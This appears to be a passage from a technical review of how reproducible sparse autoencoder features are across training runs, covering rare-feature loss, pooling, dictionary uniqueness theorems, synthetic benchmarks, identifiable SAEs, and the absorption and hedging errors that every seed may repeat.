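To test the second explanation, Lim and colleagues compared when matched features fire. The activations of a stable feature and its match had a median correlation of 0.90, while the feature's correlation with the next-closest direction in the other run was at most 0.03. Agreement between matches was even higher in the most crowded regions. Most matched features there therefore respond to the same text, which counts against the second explanation.

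This doesn't establish the first explanation, since two runs can learn the same response to the same text even if that response isn't important to the network. The shared data order may also have led the runs to divide up crowded regions in the same way. Training each run on a different data order would show how much this contributes to their agreement.

The result is compatible with the finding that unstable features fill fewer dimensions. Five hundred dimensions leave enough room for a feature to share a subspace with many others and still be far from its ten nearest neighbours. Lim and colleagues also found a weaker effect in GPT-2, where crowding alone scored 0.698.

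### What an auditor loses by discarding unstable features

Rare features are the most likely to be discarded. In a TopK dictionary for Pythia 160M, Song and colleagues grouped matched pairs by how often they fired and found that agreement rose steadily with frequency:

| Activations per million tokens | Features | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.514 |
| 2.4–54.1 | 2,542 | 0.742 |
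| 54.1–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.964 |

Lim and colleagues found that how often a feature fires only weakly predicts agreement, but they excluded any feature that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, or about 76 times per million. That rule would remove every feature in the first two rows, where agreement is lowest.

Song and colleagues argue, with support from synthetic tests, that SAEs have too few features to cover every concept in language and give more of them to common concepts. A rare concept may then get a feature in one run and none in the next. If so, the feature's absence from a run is evidence about the dictionary's capacity, but only weak evidence about whether the network has the concept.

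Their results also suggest that a low cosine usually means a real difference in content. A language model compared the descriptions of matched features and rated their similarity from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs below 0.11 averaged 1.7. A rare feature with a poor match is therefore usually absent from the other run, rather than present with a slightly different direction.

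The number of such features an auditor loses depends on the rule for keeping them. If a feature has reappearance probability $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance that it appears in at least one of nine runs is $1 - (1-p)^9$, and the chance that it appears in all nine is $p^9$. For $p = 0.3$, these are 96% and 0.002%, so a rule that requires all nine runs would keep only about one such feature in 50,000.

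| Reappearance probability | At least one run of nine | At least two | At least five | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 39% |
| 0.7 | 100% | 100% | 90% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 99.8% | 98% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0.3 | 96% | 80% | 10% | 0.002% |
| 0.1 | 61% | 23% | 0.1% | almost never |

Requiring a feature to appear in every run discards most features, even those with a reappearance probability of 0.9. Requiring a majority of runs keeps these but discards nine in ten features with a probability of 0.3. Requiring at least two runs would keep most of the features at 0.3 and still remove those that appeared only once.

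Unstable features contributed little to reconstruction or prediction in the masking tests on GPT-2, but those tests average over all text, so they could miss the harm from losing a feature that rarely fires. Suppose a feature fires on one token in a million and removing it adds 5 to the prediction loss each time. The average loss then rises by only 0.000005, which no such test would detect. An auditor looking for a rare but dangerous behaviour would care about this kind of feature.

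Many unstable features are probably accidents of a single run. But an auditor can't tell from a reappearance probability of 0.3 alone whether a feature is a rare concept, an arbitrary piece of a shared subspace or an artefact. Each possibility needs a different test. To test for a rare concept, the auditor can look at the text that activates the feature and remove the feature only on that text. To test for a piece of a subspace, the auditor has to compare the whole group of features across runs.

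### Pooling features across runs

Researchers can combine the features of several dictionaries instead of choosing one. Gerasimov and colleagues go through the features of all the runs in order and add each one to a pool unless its cosine similarity with a feature already there is 0.7 or more. They then estimate how often each pooled feature appears across the runs, choose 16,384 of these features as the starting dictionary for a new SAE, and train it briefly on about 2 million tokens.

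An SAE initialized with the features most likely to reappear explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features. Starting from randomly selected features worked somewhat less well. Starting from the features least likely to reappear gave worse results than starting from random weights, after the same brief training.

The SAE built from the most probable features also scored higher on standard benchmarks for interpretability (0.850, up from 0.818) and for predicting a label from a single feature (0.673, up from 0.656). It did slightly worse on two tests of how cleanly researchers can remove a concept by removing features. Pooling only a few runs produced most of the gain in stability.

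So an SAE can be both stable and accurate, at least if its developers can do several training runs. Gerasimov and colleagues limit this conclusion to their method and don't claim that a single run could achieve the same. They also found that some of the chosen features became less reproducible during the brief training, which suggests that reconstructing the data well required some less stable directions.

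Pooling in this way still loses rare features, because choosing the most probable ones removes the same features that a strict agreement test would. An auditor who wanted to keep them would have to keep the whole pool and record each feature's reappearance probability. The pool would be large. In Paulo and Belrose's nine runs, 35% of each dictionary appeared in no other run, so those features alone would number about 103,000, three times as many as a single dictionary holds.

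## Synthetic data in which the true features are known

Researchers choose the true features in synthetic data, so they can compare each learned dictionary with the truth (GT-MCC) as well as with those from other runs (PW-MCC). The best evidence that agreement indicates truth comes from such experiments by Song and colleagues, together with a theorem about when a sparse decomposition is unique.

### When a sparse decomposition is unique

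Suppose a vector is built as $h = Dz$, where the code $z$ has at most $k$ nonzero entries. The dictionary $D$ satisfies the spark condition at sparsity $k$ if two different codes of this kind never produce the same vector:

$$Dz = Dz' \;\Rightarrow\; z = z' \qquad \text{for all } z, z' \text{ with at most } k \text{ nonzero entries}$$

The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of columns. Two codes with $k$ nonzero entries each differ in at most $2k$ places, so the condition holds exactly when the spark is greater than $2k$. For example, three directions in a plane, no two of them parallel, have a spark of 3. If one feature is active at a time, the code is unique, because the lines along these directions meet only at the origin. If two are active, the code is not unique, because any two of the directions can rebuild every point in the plane. Any $d+1$ columns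 in $d$ dimensions are linearly dependent, so an overcomplete dictionary can meet the condition only if $2k$ is at most $d$.

Song and colleagues adapted their uniqueness theorem from Hillar and Sommer's (2011) *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* Besides the spark condition, the original theorem assumes that the examples are exactly $k$-sparse, and numerous and varied enough. Under these conditions, any dictionary of the same size that reproduces every example exactly, using at most $k$ active features for each, is the true one up to the order, scale and sign of its columns.

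For $k = 1$, each example lies along one true column, so a rival that rebuilds it from one column must have a column on the same line. For larger $k$, the argument starts with $k\binom{n}{k}$ varied examples built from one combination of $k$ true features. The rival has only $\binom{n}{k}$ combinations, so it must use the same one for at least $k$ of these examples. Those $k$ examples determine the subspace spanned by the true combination, so the rival's combination spans it too. Repeating this for every combination matches all the subspaces, and their intersections identify the single features. With $k = 2$, for example, the plane of features A and B meets the plane of A and C along A.

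This is where the theorem's figure of $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ examples comes from. Hillar and Sommer show that fewer are enough if the examples are random. With probability 1, $k+1$ from each combination are sufficient.

### Whether activations meet the conditions

The theorem applies only if a network's activations are sums of at most $k$ features, each with a fixed direction. TopK training can't ensure this, because it makes the code exactly sparse without changing the activations.

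The TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2 also left part of the variance unexplained, so their reconstruction wasn't exact. Some error is tolerable in principle. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) proves that dictionaries that reproduce the data closely enough must be close to each other, and gives partial guarantees when the learned dictionary is larger than the true one. But the error has to be small, and nobody knows how many true features a language model has.

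The data are also less varied than the theorem requires. No training set has close to the required number of examples, and many combinations of features never occur because the concepts exclude each other.

Researchers can't easily check whether a learned dictionary meets the spark condition, because computing the spark is NP-hard (*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency*, 2025). They instead use substitutes such as mutual coherence, the largest absolute cosine between two columns. A coherence below $1/(2k-1)$, where $k$ is the number of active features, guarantees uniqueness. For 64 active features, that limit is 0.008. But in any set of 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, some pair has a cosine of at least 0.035, so no dictionary of that size can pass this test, even if it satisfies the spark condition.

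Song and colleagues argue that TopK training leads to the spark condition by itself. If the encoder can recover every $k$-sparse code from its decoded vector, then no two codes can share a vector, because the encoder would have to return both. They prove that this recovery is possible if reconstruction is perfect and every possible $k$-sparse code occurs in the training data, but concede that nobody can verify the second requirement on a finite dataset.

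The usual encoder can't meet these requirements in an overcomplete dictionary if two or more features can be active. It computes each feature's strength as a weighted sum of the entries of $h$. To get the strength of feature $i$ right whatever else is active, its weights must give 1 on $a_i$ and 0 on every other column. For all features together, this means

$$W_{enc}\,W_{dec} = I_n$$

which is impossible when $n > d$, because the product has rank at most $d$. The theorem therefore describes an ideal that such SAEs can approach but not reach.

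### Recovery at three dictionary sizes

In their simplest test, Song and colleagues drew 16 random true features in 8 dimensions and built 50,000 examples, each from three randomly chosen features with random strengths. They then trained SAEs with 16 features from five seeds, using the correct $k$ for the TopK SAEs. TopK reached a GT-MCC of 0.97, and the standard SAE with an L1 penalty reached 0.63. For both types, PW-MCC rose with GT-MCC during training and ended at a similar value.

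There are only 560 ways to choose three features from 16, so the data contained about 89 examples of each combination. Four random examples of each are enough for uniqueness. The next two experiments had eight features active at a time. With 80 true features, that already allows 29 billion combinations, so 50,000 examples could cover almost none of them.

| Dictionary | True features | Learned features | GT-MCC | Pairs it averages | PW-MCC | Pairs it averages |
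|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 16 | 16 | 0.97 | 16 | similar | 16 |
| Too large | 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 80 | 0.77 | 160 |
| Too small | 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 80 | 0.60 | 80 |

In the too-large dictionary, the learned features are accurate but agree less between runs. Part of the gap arises because GT-MCC matches each of the 80 true features to one learned feature and ignores the other 80 learned features, while PW-MCC includes all 160. For example, if the 80 matched features had an average cosine of 0.9 between runs and the other 80 averaged 0.64, PW-MCC would be 0.77.

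The spare features can be correct. Song and colleagues found that an SAE with excess capacity learns several good versions of the same true feature, and that which versions match best varies from run to run. They call this selection ambiguity. Suppose there are two perpendicular true features, A and B, and the dictionary has room for three. One run learns A, A and B, and another learns A, B and B. Every learned feature matches a true feature exactly, so GT-MCC is 1. But one-to-one matching has to pair a leftover A with a leftover B, so PW-MCC is 0.67.

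In the too-small dictionary, GT-MCC leaves out 720 of the 800 true features, so an SAE with a perfect score would have recovered only a tenth of them. Two runs could each learn 80 true features perfectly and have none in common.

One dictionary can be too large for some concepts and too small for others. Song and colleagues divided 800 true features into ten equal groups, made some groups more common than others, and trained SAEs with 80 features. The number of learned features $D_i$ that went to group $i$ depended on how often the group occurred, $p_i$:

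$$D_i = n\,\frac{p_i^{\beta}}{\sum_j p_j^{\beta}}, \qquad \beta \approx 1.3 \text{ to } 1.5$$

When the most common group occurred ten times as often as the rarest, this formula assigned about 36 of the 80 learned features to the most common group and fewer than two to the rarest. Recovery was also better for the common groups.

### What disagreement proves

If two runs have both found the same true feature, they can't be far from each other. Let the learned directions $a$ and $b$ make angles $\alpha$ and $\beta$ with the true direction $t$. The angle between $a$ and $b$ is at most $\alpha + \beta$, so as long as the sum is below 180 degrees,

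$$\cos(a,b) \;\geq\; \cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

*A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity* (2021) derives this form of the inequality. If the features from both runs are within an angle $\alpha$ of the true feature, they are within $2\alpha$ of each other, and the bound becomes $2\cos^2\alpha - 1$. Two features that each have a cosine of 0.95 with the true feature must therefore have a cosine of at least $2 \times 0.9025 - 1 = 0.805$ with each other. The bound also holds for the absolute cosines in MCC, because reversing a direction doesn't affect the argument, as *Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations* (2012) shows.

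| Cosine of each run with the truth | Lowest possible cosine between runs | Typical cosine if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 0.95 | 0.805 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| 0.71 | 0 | 0.50 |

For given cosines with the true feature, the cosine between the two runs is lowest when their errors point in opposite directions. In a space with many dimensions, independent errors are nearly perpendicular, so the cosine between runs is close to the product of their cosines with the true feature.

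An auditor can also use the bound in reverse, to interpret disagreement. If two learned features have a cosine of $c$ with each other, then for any given true feature, at least one of them has a cosine of no more than $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$ with it. At the usual threshold of 0.7, that limit is 0.92, so both could still be fairly accurate versions of the same true feature. The Supreme Court feature that Paulo and Belrose describe had a cosine of only 0.10 with its assigned partner, which gives a limit of 0.74, so the two can't both be good versions of the same true feature. But each could be an exact version of a different one, in which case the disagreement shows only that each run missed a feature that the other found.

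For dictionaries of the true size, the bound also holds for the averages. If two runs have the same GT-MCC, their PW-MCC is at least $2(\text{GT-MCC})^2 - 1$, or 0.88 for runs at 0.97. A low PW-MCC then proves that at least one run is inaccurate. When the dictionary is too large, the bound covers only the features matched to the truth, which is why Song and colleagues could observe a PW-MCC of 0.77 with a GT-MCC of 0.95. When the dictionary is too small, no such bound holds, because the two runs may have learned different true features.

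Even perfect agreement between runs does not limit how far the learned features can be from the true ones. If two perpendicular true features always occur together at equal strength, every run can learn the direction midway between them. PW-MCC would then be 1, but the learned feature would have a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with each true feature.

### How far agreement can stand in for truth

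Song and colleagues call PW-MCC a justifiable proxy for ground-truth alignment. They say that in their synthetic experiments it correlated strongly with GT-MCC and "served as a practical lower bound". If PW-MCC were always a lower bound on GT-MCC, a high PW-MCC would guarantee accurate features, but geometry doesn't provide that guarantee.

PW-MCC stayed near or below GT-MCC in the reported experiments, but the data were unlikely to lead different seeds to the same mistake. The true features were random directions, and each example combined features chosen at random, either from the whole set or from within one group. No feature depended on another, and the researchers added no noise. In the main experiments, they also set $k$ to its true value. The remaining errors came largely from the starting weights and limited capacity, which tend to reduce agreement as well as accuracy. The two scores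 may therefore not correlate on data that lead every run to the same wrong answer, as in absorption, where a specific feature takes over part of a general one.

Even on these data, agreement could change while accuracy stayed about the same. Song and colleagues divided 800 true features into 1, 10, 50 or 100 equally common groups and trained 80-feature SAEs from three seeds. Agreement between runs (PW-MCC) rose steadily from 0.621 to 0.665, but accuracy (GT-MCC) stayed near 0.74. The data had 20 dimensions, and random directions in so few dimensions are often fairly close to each other, so part of both scores is due to chance.

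Another experiment varied $k$ on data with eight true features active at a time. GT-MCC was highest when the SAE also used eight, and it fell steeply for smaller values and gradually for larger ones. Song and colleagues recommend using PW-MCC to choose $k$ on real activations, but they scored this experiment only by GT-MCC. They also warn that high agreement with poor reconstruction may indicate "consistent but incomplete feature recovery", in which case PW-MCC would be misleading. The data had only eight dimensions, so any eight independent directions could reconstruct every example, and the codes weren't unique even at the correct $k$.

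The standard (L1) SAE recovered the true features much less well than TopK in the matched test, but it was the more reproducible type in Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison on GPT-2. The data and settings differ, so the results don't contradict each other, but it would be risky to infer from the GPT-2 result that L1 features are closer to the truth.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built synthetic data that include much of what the earlier tests left out. The data have 16,384 true features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Some features tend to occur together. Others form hierarchies, in which a specific feature can be active only when its more general parent is, and two features with the same parent are never active together. They gave the SAEs 4,096 features, assuming that real dictionaries are also smaller than the true set.

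No type of SAE recovered the features cleanly. The researchers scored each learned feature by how well its activity predicted the activity of the closest true feature. The best type, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size, reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the data contained the information needed to detect those features. With stronger correlations between features, the SAEs explained more variance but predicted the true features slightly less well, which fits earlier findings that narrow SAEs merge correlated features into one.

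Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used five seeds per setting, and for most types of SAE the scores varied too little between seeds to see in their plots. Unlucky starting weights therefore don't explain the shortfall. But two runs can have the same score and make different errors. The benchmark's metrics compare each SAE only with the truth, so they don't show whether the seeds agreed on their errors, or whether PW-MCC still tracks GT-MCC on such data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how strong the correlations or how deep the hierarchies should be to resemble a real network.

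### Identifiable sparse autoencoders

*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) names the two properties that PW-MCC and GT-MCC measure. A method is statistically identifiable if retraining gives the same representation each time, and structurally identifiable if it gives the correct one each time. Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability, but the reverse holds only with extra assumptions about how the data arose.

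In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) pursue only statistical identifiability, which they regard as a minimum requirement. They want two runs to learn matching dictionaries and to activate the same features on the same input.

Their instability theorem shows that the first kind of agreement doesn't ensure the second. They construct a dictionary with two perpendicular directions $e_1$ and $e_2$ and two tilted directions in the same plane. If the tilted ones point along $e_1 + \tfrac12 e_2$ and $\tfrac12 e_1 + e_2$, then

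$$3e_1 + 3e_2 = 2\left(e_1 + \tfrac12 e_2\right) + 2\left(\tfrac12 e_1 + e_2\right)$$

One encoder can use the perpendicular pair and another the tilted pair, with the same reconstruction and the same number of active features. Two runs could therefore have identical dictionaries but represent every input in that plane with different features. The paper's abstract says this shows theoretically that SAEs are "highly unstable", but the proof establishes only that such a dictionary exists, not that training tends to find one.

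The problem occurs in practice. Two TopK SAEs with 4,096 features, trained on Pythia 160M, had a PW-MCC of 0.813. But after the researchers matched the features, the sets active on the same input had an average overlap (intersection divided by union) of only 0.398. With 40 features active in each run, that is about 23 in common.

Nelson and colleagues also prove a positive result. Instead of the spark condition, they require that features which are active together, or in any two observed inputs, be close to perpendicular. Formally, for any code $z$ that uses only the features active in either of two observed inputs,

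$$(1-\delta)\,\|z\|^2 \;\leq\; \|Dz\|^2 \;\leq\; (1+\delta)\,\|z\|^2$$

for some $\delta$ below 1. If the inputs are also varied enough and the reconstruction error is small on all of them, two runs must have nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same codes. While checking the proof in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics, with help from GPT-6 Astra, the researchers found that their original assumption about variety was too weak. They replaced it and repaired the proof.

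This theorem can apply to data in which many combinations of features never occur, but only if the error is small. With 40 active features and activations scaled to length 1, the error must be at most around 1% of that length. The most accurate SAE that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia had a typical error of about 38%.

They make three changes to the TopK SAE:

- AbsTopK keeps the $k$ entries with the largest absolute values, so that features can be active with a negative strength. An ordinary TopK SAE needs two opposite features to cover both directions.
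- A penalty discourages features that compete for the same input from pointing in similar directions. AbsTopK with this penalty is called iSAE.
- A multistep encoder revises its code five times instead of computing it in one pass. Adding it gives iSAE-ME.

They tested each change on synthetic data with 4,096 true features in 768 dimensions, 40 of them active at a time, and on Pythia 160M:

| SAE | Synthetic: PW-MCC | Synthetic: overlap of active features | Pythia: PW-MCC | Pythia: overlap of active features | Pythia: reconstruction error |
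|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.166 |
| AbsTopK | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.177 |
| iSAE | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.179 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.148 |

On the synthetic data, TopK did much worse than in Song and colleagues' matched test. One likely reason is that the true features could have negative strengths, which this TopK SAE can't represent directly. AbsTopK fixed most of the disagreement between dictionaries, but the runs still often activated different features. The one-pass encoder caused most of this mismatch, because when Nelson and colleagues replaced it with a slower search method and kept the same dictionaries, the overlap rose from 0.487 to 0.914. The multistep encoder fixed this problem, and reconstruction error fell to 0.001. They report how well these runs agreed but not how close they came to the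 true dictionary. With so little error, though, the uniqueness results suggest that the runs found it.

The improvement did not carry over to Pythia, where iSAE-ME had the lowest reconstruction error but also the lowest agreement, below even ordinary TopK. The same was true on DINOv2, a vision model. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck in different solutions, but say the dictionaries may also be too small. The most reproducible SAE on Pythia was AbsTopK, without the penalty or the multistep encoder.

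AbsTopK, the most reproducible of the four SAEs, scored lowest on two tests of usefulness. At predicting known concepts from its features, it scored 0.906, only slightly below TopK's 0.909. On a test of whether removing a feature affects only the intended concept, it scored 0.031, compared with 0.043 for TopK.

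## Errors that every seed repeats

The best evidence that agreement indicates real features comes from synthetic data in which no true feature depended on another. Real concepts often do depend on each other. For example, every labrador is a dog. When a specific feature occurs only together with a general one, the single best solution to the training objective can be a dictionary that contains a wrong feature. Perfect training would then produce the same error with every seed.

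### A wrong dictionary that no other can beat

Let $p$ be the direction of a general feature and $c$ the direction of a specific one, both of length 1 and at right angles. The specific feature never occurs alone, so an input that contains either of them is $p$ or $p + c$. Leave out the decoder's offset for now, and suppose a dictionary with columns of length 1 and non-negative strengths rebuilds an input $h$ exactly. By the triangle inequality,

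$$\|h\| = \Big\|\sum_i z_i\,a_i\Big\| \;\leq\; \sum_i z_i\,\|a_i\| = \sum_i z_i$$

The right-hand side is the total strength, which the L1 penalty measures. It can never be less than the length of the input.

| Input | Lowest possible total | True dictionary $\{p,\ c\}$ | Dictionary $\{p,\ (p+c)/\sqrt{2}\}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $p + c$ | 1.41 | 2 | 1.41 |

The dictionary in the last column reaches the limit on both inputs. The two sides of the inequality are equal only if every active feature points the same way as $h$, so any dictionary that reaches both limits must have one feature along $p$ and one along $p + c$. Among dictionaries with two features, only this one does, so it is the best however rarely $c$ occurs.

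The result also holds when reconstruction isn't exact. For any input longer than $\lambda/2$, the lowest possible loss is $\lambda\|h\| - \lambda^2/4$, and again only features that point along $h$ can reach it. An ordinary one-pass encoder can produce the right strengths, with weights $p - c$ for one feature, $\sqrt{2}\,c$ for the other, and an offset of $-\lambda/2$ on both. So the same dictionary is the best solution for a complete SAE at any $\lambda$ below 2.

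Restoring the decoder's offset may not change much. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that the best offset for exact reconstruction in a wide dictionary is the geometric median, the point with the smallest average distance to the data. If more than half of the inputs contain neither feature, the median is zero.

Suppose $p$ stands for "dog" and $c$ for "labrador". The mixed feature is correctly active exactly when a labrador is present, but its direction is wrong because it is half "dog". The other feature still has the correct direction, "dog", but it is wrongly inactive on labradors, so it now means "dog, but not a labrador".

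Perfectly trained runs would agree completely, with a PW-MCC of 1. Their GT-MCC would be 0.85, because the mixed feature has a cosine of 0.71 with $c$. At the usual threshold of 0.7, both features would count as recovered even when compared with the true features.

The error depends on $c$ never occurring alone. With non-negative strengths, the wrong dictionary can't rebuild $c$ when it occurs alone, so two features that also occur separately would need their own directions. But if the dictionary has room for a third feature, the triangle inequality favours adding one along $p + c$, such as a "red triangle" feature beside "red" and "triangle". In Dorrell's limiting case, where the dictionary is wide enough, a best solution uses one feature for each direction in which data points lie.

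### Absorption in trained SAEs

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) described this error in language models and named it. They also trained small SAEs on four perpendicular true features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only with another, the SAE learned the pattern above and still recovered the two independent features.

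They also proved that, within one family of dictionaries, more absorption always means a lower loss. Their proof lets the mixed column grow longer than 1, but the conclusion also holds at length 1. Let the mixed feature point along $c + \delta p$, where $\delta = 0$ is the true dictionary and $\delta = 1$ is full absorption. The total strength needed for $p + c$ is then

$$1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$$

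which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41. An SAE that started at the true dictionary could therefore lower its loss by moving away from it.

For their test on real networks, they asked Gemma-2 2B for the first letter of a word and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read the letter from the model's activations. They then looked for SAE features that also detected the first letter. In one SAE, a feature for words that start with S worked well overall, with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not activate on the word "short", where a feature for "short" activated instead. The "short" feature's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the S feature's cosine, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

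Data that contain only $p$ and $p + c$ could equally have come from two mutually exclusive features, so calling the mixed feature wrong requires other evidence. Here, ablation provided that evidence. Ablating the "short" feature greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. When the researchers first removed the probe's direction from that feature, ablating the rest had no significant effect. So the model was using the "starts with S" direction on a word where the "starts with S" feature did not activate.

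Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. They consider their measure conservative because it counts only cases where the main feature is completely inactive and one other feature clearly dominates. In another synthetic test, where the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general feature stayed active when both were present, but at 0.67 of its normal strength.

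Later work mostly supports their explanation. Dorrell derived conditions that any local optimum of the L1 objective must meet. A feature that is active only when another is violates these conditions unless the two directions are identical. He checked an SAE trained on GPT-2 and found no violation among 14 million pairs of features. He did find violations when he ran the SAE on French or German text or on code, so the test can detect them. However, the conditions assume an ideal encoder, and Dorrell checked the pairs for only some of the features.

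Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for a different error, in which several specific features collapse into one shared direction. Suppose $k$ of them are active, each differs from the shared direction by $\alpha$, and the SAE has a penalty of $\lambda$ per active feature. Separate features cost $k\lambda$, while a single shared one costs $\lambda$ plus a reconstruction error of $\alpha^2 k$. The shared direction is cheaper when

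$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

In all 30 of their synthetic settings, the switch occurred within 15% of this value.

Researchers still use the first-letter test, and *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends it to families of concepts. The problem disappears under some conditions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the true dictionary is optimal when features are so rare that nearly every input contains at most one, a condition that rules out hierarchies. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) predict that large enough dictionaries with suitable sparsity recover general and specific features together.

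### Hedging in dictionaries that are too small

Absorption occurs when the dictionary has room for both features. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studies dictionaries too small to hold both. Ideally, a dictionary with room for only one feature would learn $p$ and ignore $c$. But mixing some of $c$ into the learned feature lowers reconstruction error, because the feature then captures part of both.

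Let $P_p$ be the probability that $p$ occurs alone and $P_{pc}$ the probability that both occur. If the encoder and decoder use the same direction, at an angle $\theta$ from $p$ towards $c$, the average squared length that the feature captures is

$$P_p\cos^2\theta + P_{pc}(\cos\theta + \sin\theta)^2$$

This has a single peak, where $\tan 2\theta = 2P_{pc}/P_p$. In one of their experiments, $p$ was present in 25% of inputs and $c$ in a fifth of those, so $p$ appeared without $c$ in 20% of inputs ($P_p = 0.20$) and with $c$ in 5% ($P_{pc} = 0.05$). The peak is then at 13.3 degrees, where the feature's component along $c$ is 0.24 times its component along $p$. In the SAE they trained, the ratio was about a quarter.

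The sparsity penalty doesn't help in this case, since leaning towards $c$ never makes the feature active on more inputs. Hedging also occurs without a strict hierarchy. If two features tend to occur together and the SAE has room for only one, the learned feature includes some of the other, although a strong enough penalty can prevent this when the correlation is weak. If they tend to avoid each other, it includes a negative amount of the other, which the penalty doesn't prevent. When the SAE had room for both, it learned correlated features correctly as long as neither depended strictly on the other.

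The researchers looked for hedging in language models by adding 64 new features to a trained SAE and continuing training. If an old feature had been hedging, it should lose the part that a new feature now covers. They measured how far the old features moved along the new features' directions, compared with an identical SAE without the additions, and subtracted the movement expected along random directions. On Gemma-2 2B, this score was highest for dictionaries of 4,096 features or fewer, but stayed above zero even at 65,536. In one SAE, a new feature for stylesheets in web pages mostly replaced an old feature for the HTML attribute used to link them. The random baseline may be too low, because features probably move more along directions common in the data than along random ones.

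Training nested dictionaries reduces absorption by making the small inner dictionaries reconstruct the input on their own, but those small dictionaries hedge more. Chanin and colleagues made the two errors nearly cancel in a synthetic example by reweighting the loss. Reweighting also improved several benchmark scores on Gemma, but they don't expect one set of loss weights to fix every feature. In these experiments, the kind of error depends on the objective and the dictionary size, which all seeds share.

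### Too few active features

Limiting the number of active features too tightly has a similar effect. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, built data from five perpendicular features, with two present on average and one correlated with the other four. They used BatchTopK, which sets the number of active features over a whole batch, so the average per input can be fractional. With an average of 2, the SAE learned the true features. With an average of 1.8, it mixed the correlated feature into the other four. A better seed could not have prevented this error, because the SAE had started at the true dictionary.

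They proved a general version for a simple TopK SAE. If some inputs contain more true features than the SAE can use, the true dictionary isn't even a local optimum. The theorem predicts mixing whenever two features sometimes occur together, even if they are uncorrelated, but their trained SAEs did not mix features when the correlation was zero. This is probably because a trained SAE can put the average of what it misses into its decoder's offset, while the SAE in the theorem has no offsets.

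One of their worked examples also involves absorption. In it, $p$ occurs alone 40% of the time, $p$ and $c$ occur together 40% of the time, and the SAE may use only one feature per input. With the other feature held at $c$, tilting the $p$ feature towards $c$ reduces the average error from 0.4 to 0.154. If both features can move, the pair $\{p,\ (p+c)/\sqrt{2}\}$ reduces the error to zero.

In a larger test with 50 true features, 11 of them present on average, an SAE limited to 5 active features had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while the true dictionary under the same limit had an error of 4.88. A researcher choosing between them by reconstruction error would reject the true dictionary. When the researchers raised the limit from 2 to 11 during training, the SAE kept many wrong features. Lowering the limit from 20 to 11 did not cause this problem.

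The correct number of active features is unknown for real models, so they use the average absolute cosine similarity between features of the same dictionary, which rises when many features share a mixed-in component. On Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this average rose sharply below about 200 active features, and the features were best at predicting known concepts near the same point. Most public SAEs in their survey used fewer than 100 active features. They recommend the measure for ruling out bad settings, since some of its curves are too flat to identify the best one.

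This is a problem for anyone who chooses sparsity by agreement between runs. Gerasimov et al. and Song et al. both got their most reproducible TopK features when few were active at a time. Nobody knows the correct number of active features for their models, but if it is anywhere near 200, agreement was highest where the features were probably most mixed.

### Whether seeds share the same errors

There is little direct evidence on whether different seeds repeat the same errors. Chanin and his co-authors used several seeds in the hedging and sparsity papers, but only to show how much their scores varied. Neither those papers nor the absorption paper reports matching the wrong features of one run with those of another. The first-letter test would make this comparison easy. Suppose each of two runs absorbs a tenth of the words that start with S. The runs should share about 1% of all S words if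 the seed determines which ones are absorbed, and close to 10% if the objective does.

We should expect some variation between runs, partly because real training is imperfect. The two Llama SAEs of Paulo and Belrose shared only 30% of their features, so even if there is a unique best dictionary, at least one of them didn't reach it. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) suggest why. They study wrong solutions in which each learned feature responds to a whole group of true ones, and prove that for every such grouping an encoder can produce, there is a point where changing the encoder alone or the decoder alone can't reduce the loss. Ten features can be grouped in more than 115,000 ways, though an encoder may not be able to produce all of them. Changing both parts together might still reduce the loss, so the theorem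 doesn't prove that training stops at such a point.

An experiment on Llama 3.1 8B suggests that ordinary training doesn't reach the best solution, because restarting dead features partway through lowered the final loss. In an example of absorption, one feature responds only to border collies and another to all other dog breeds, but a different seed could just as well single out huskies.

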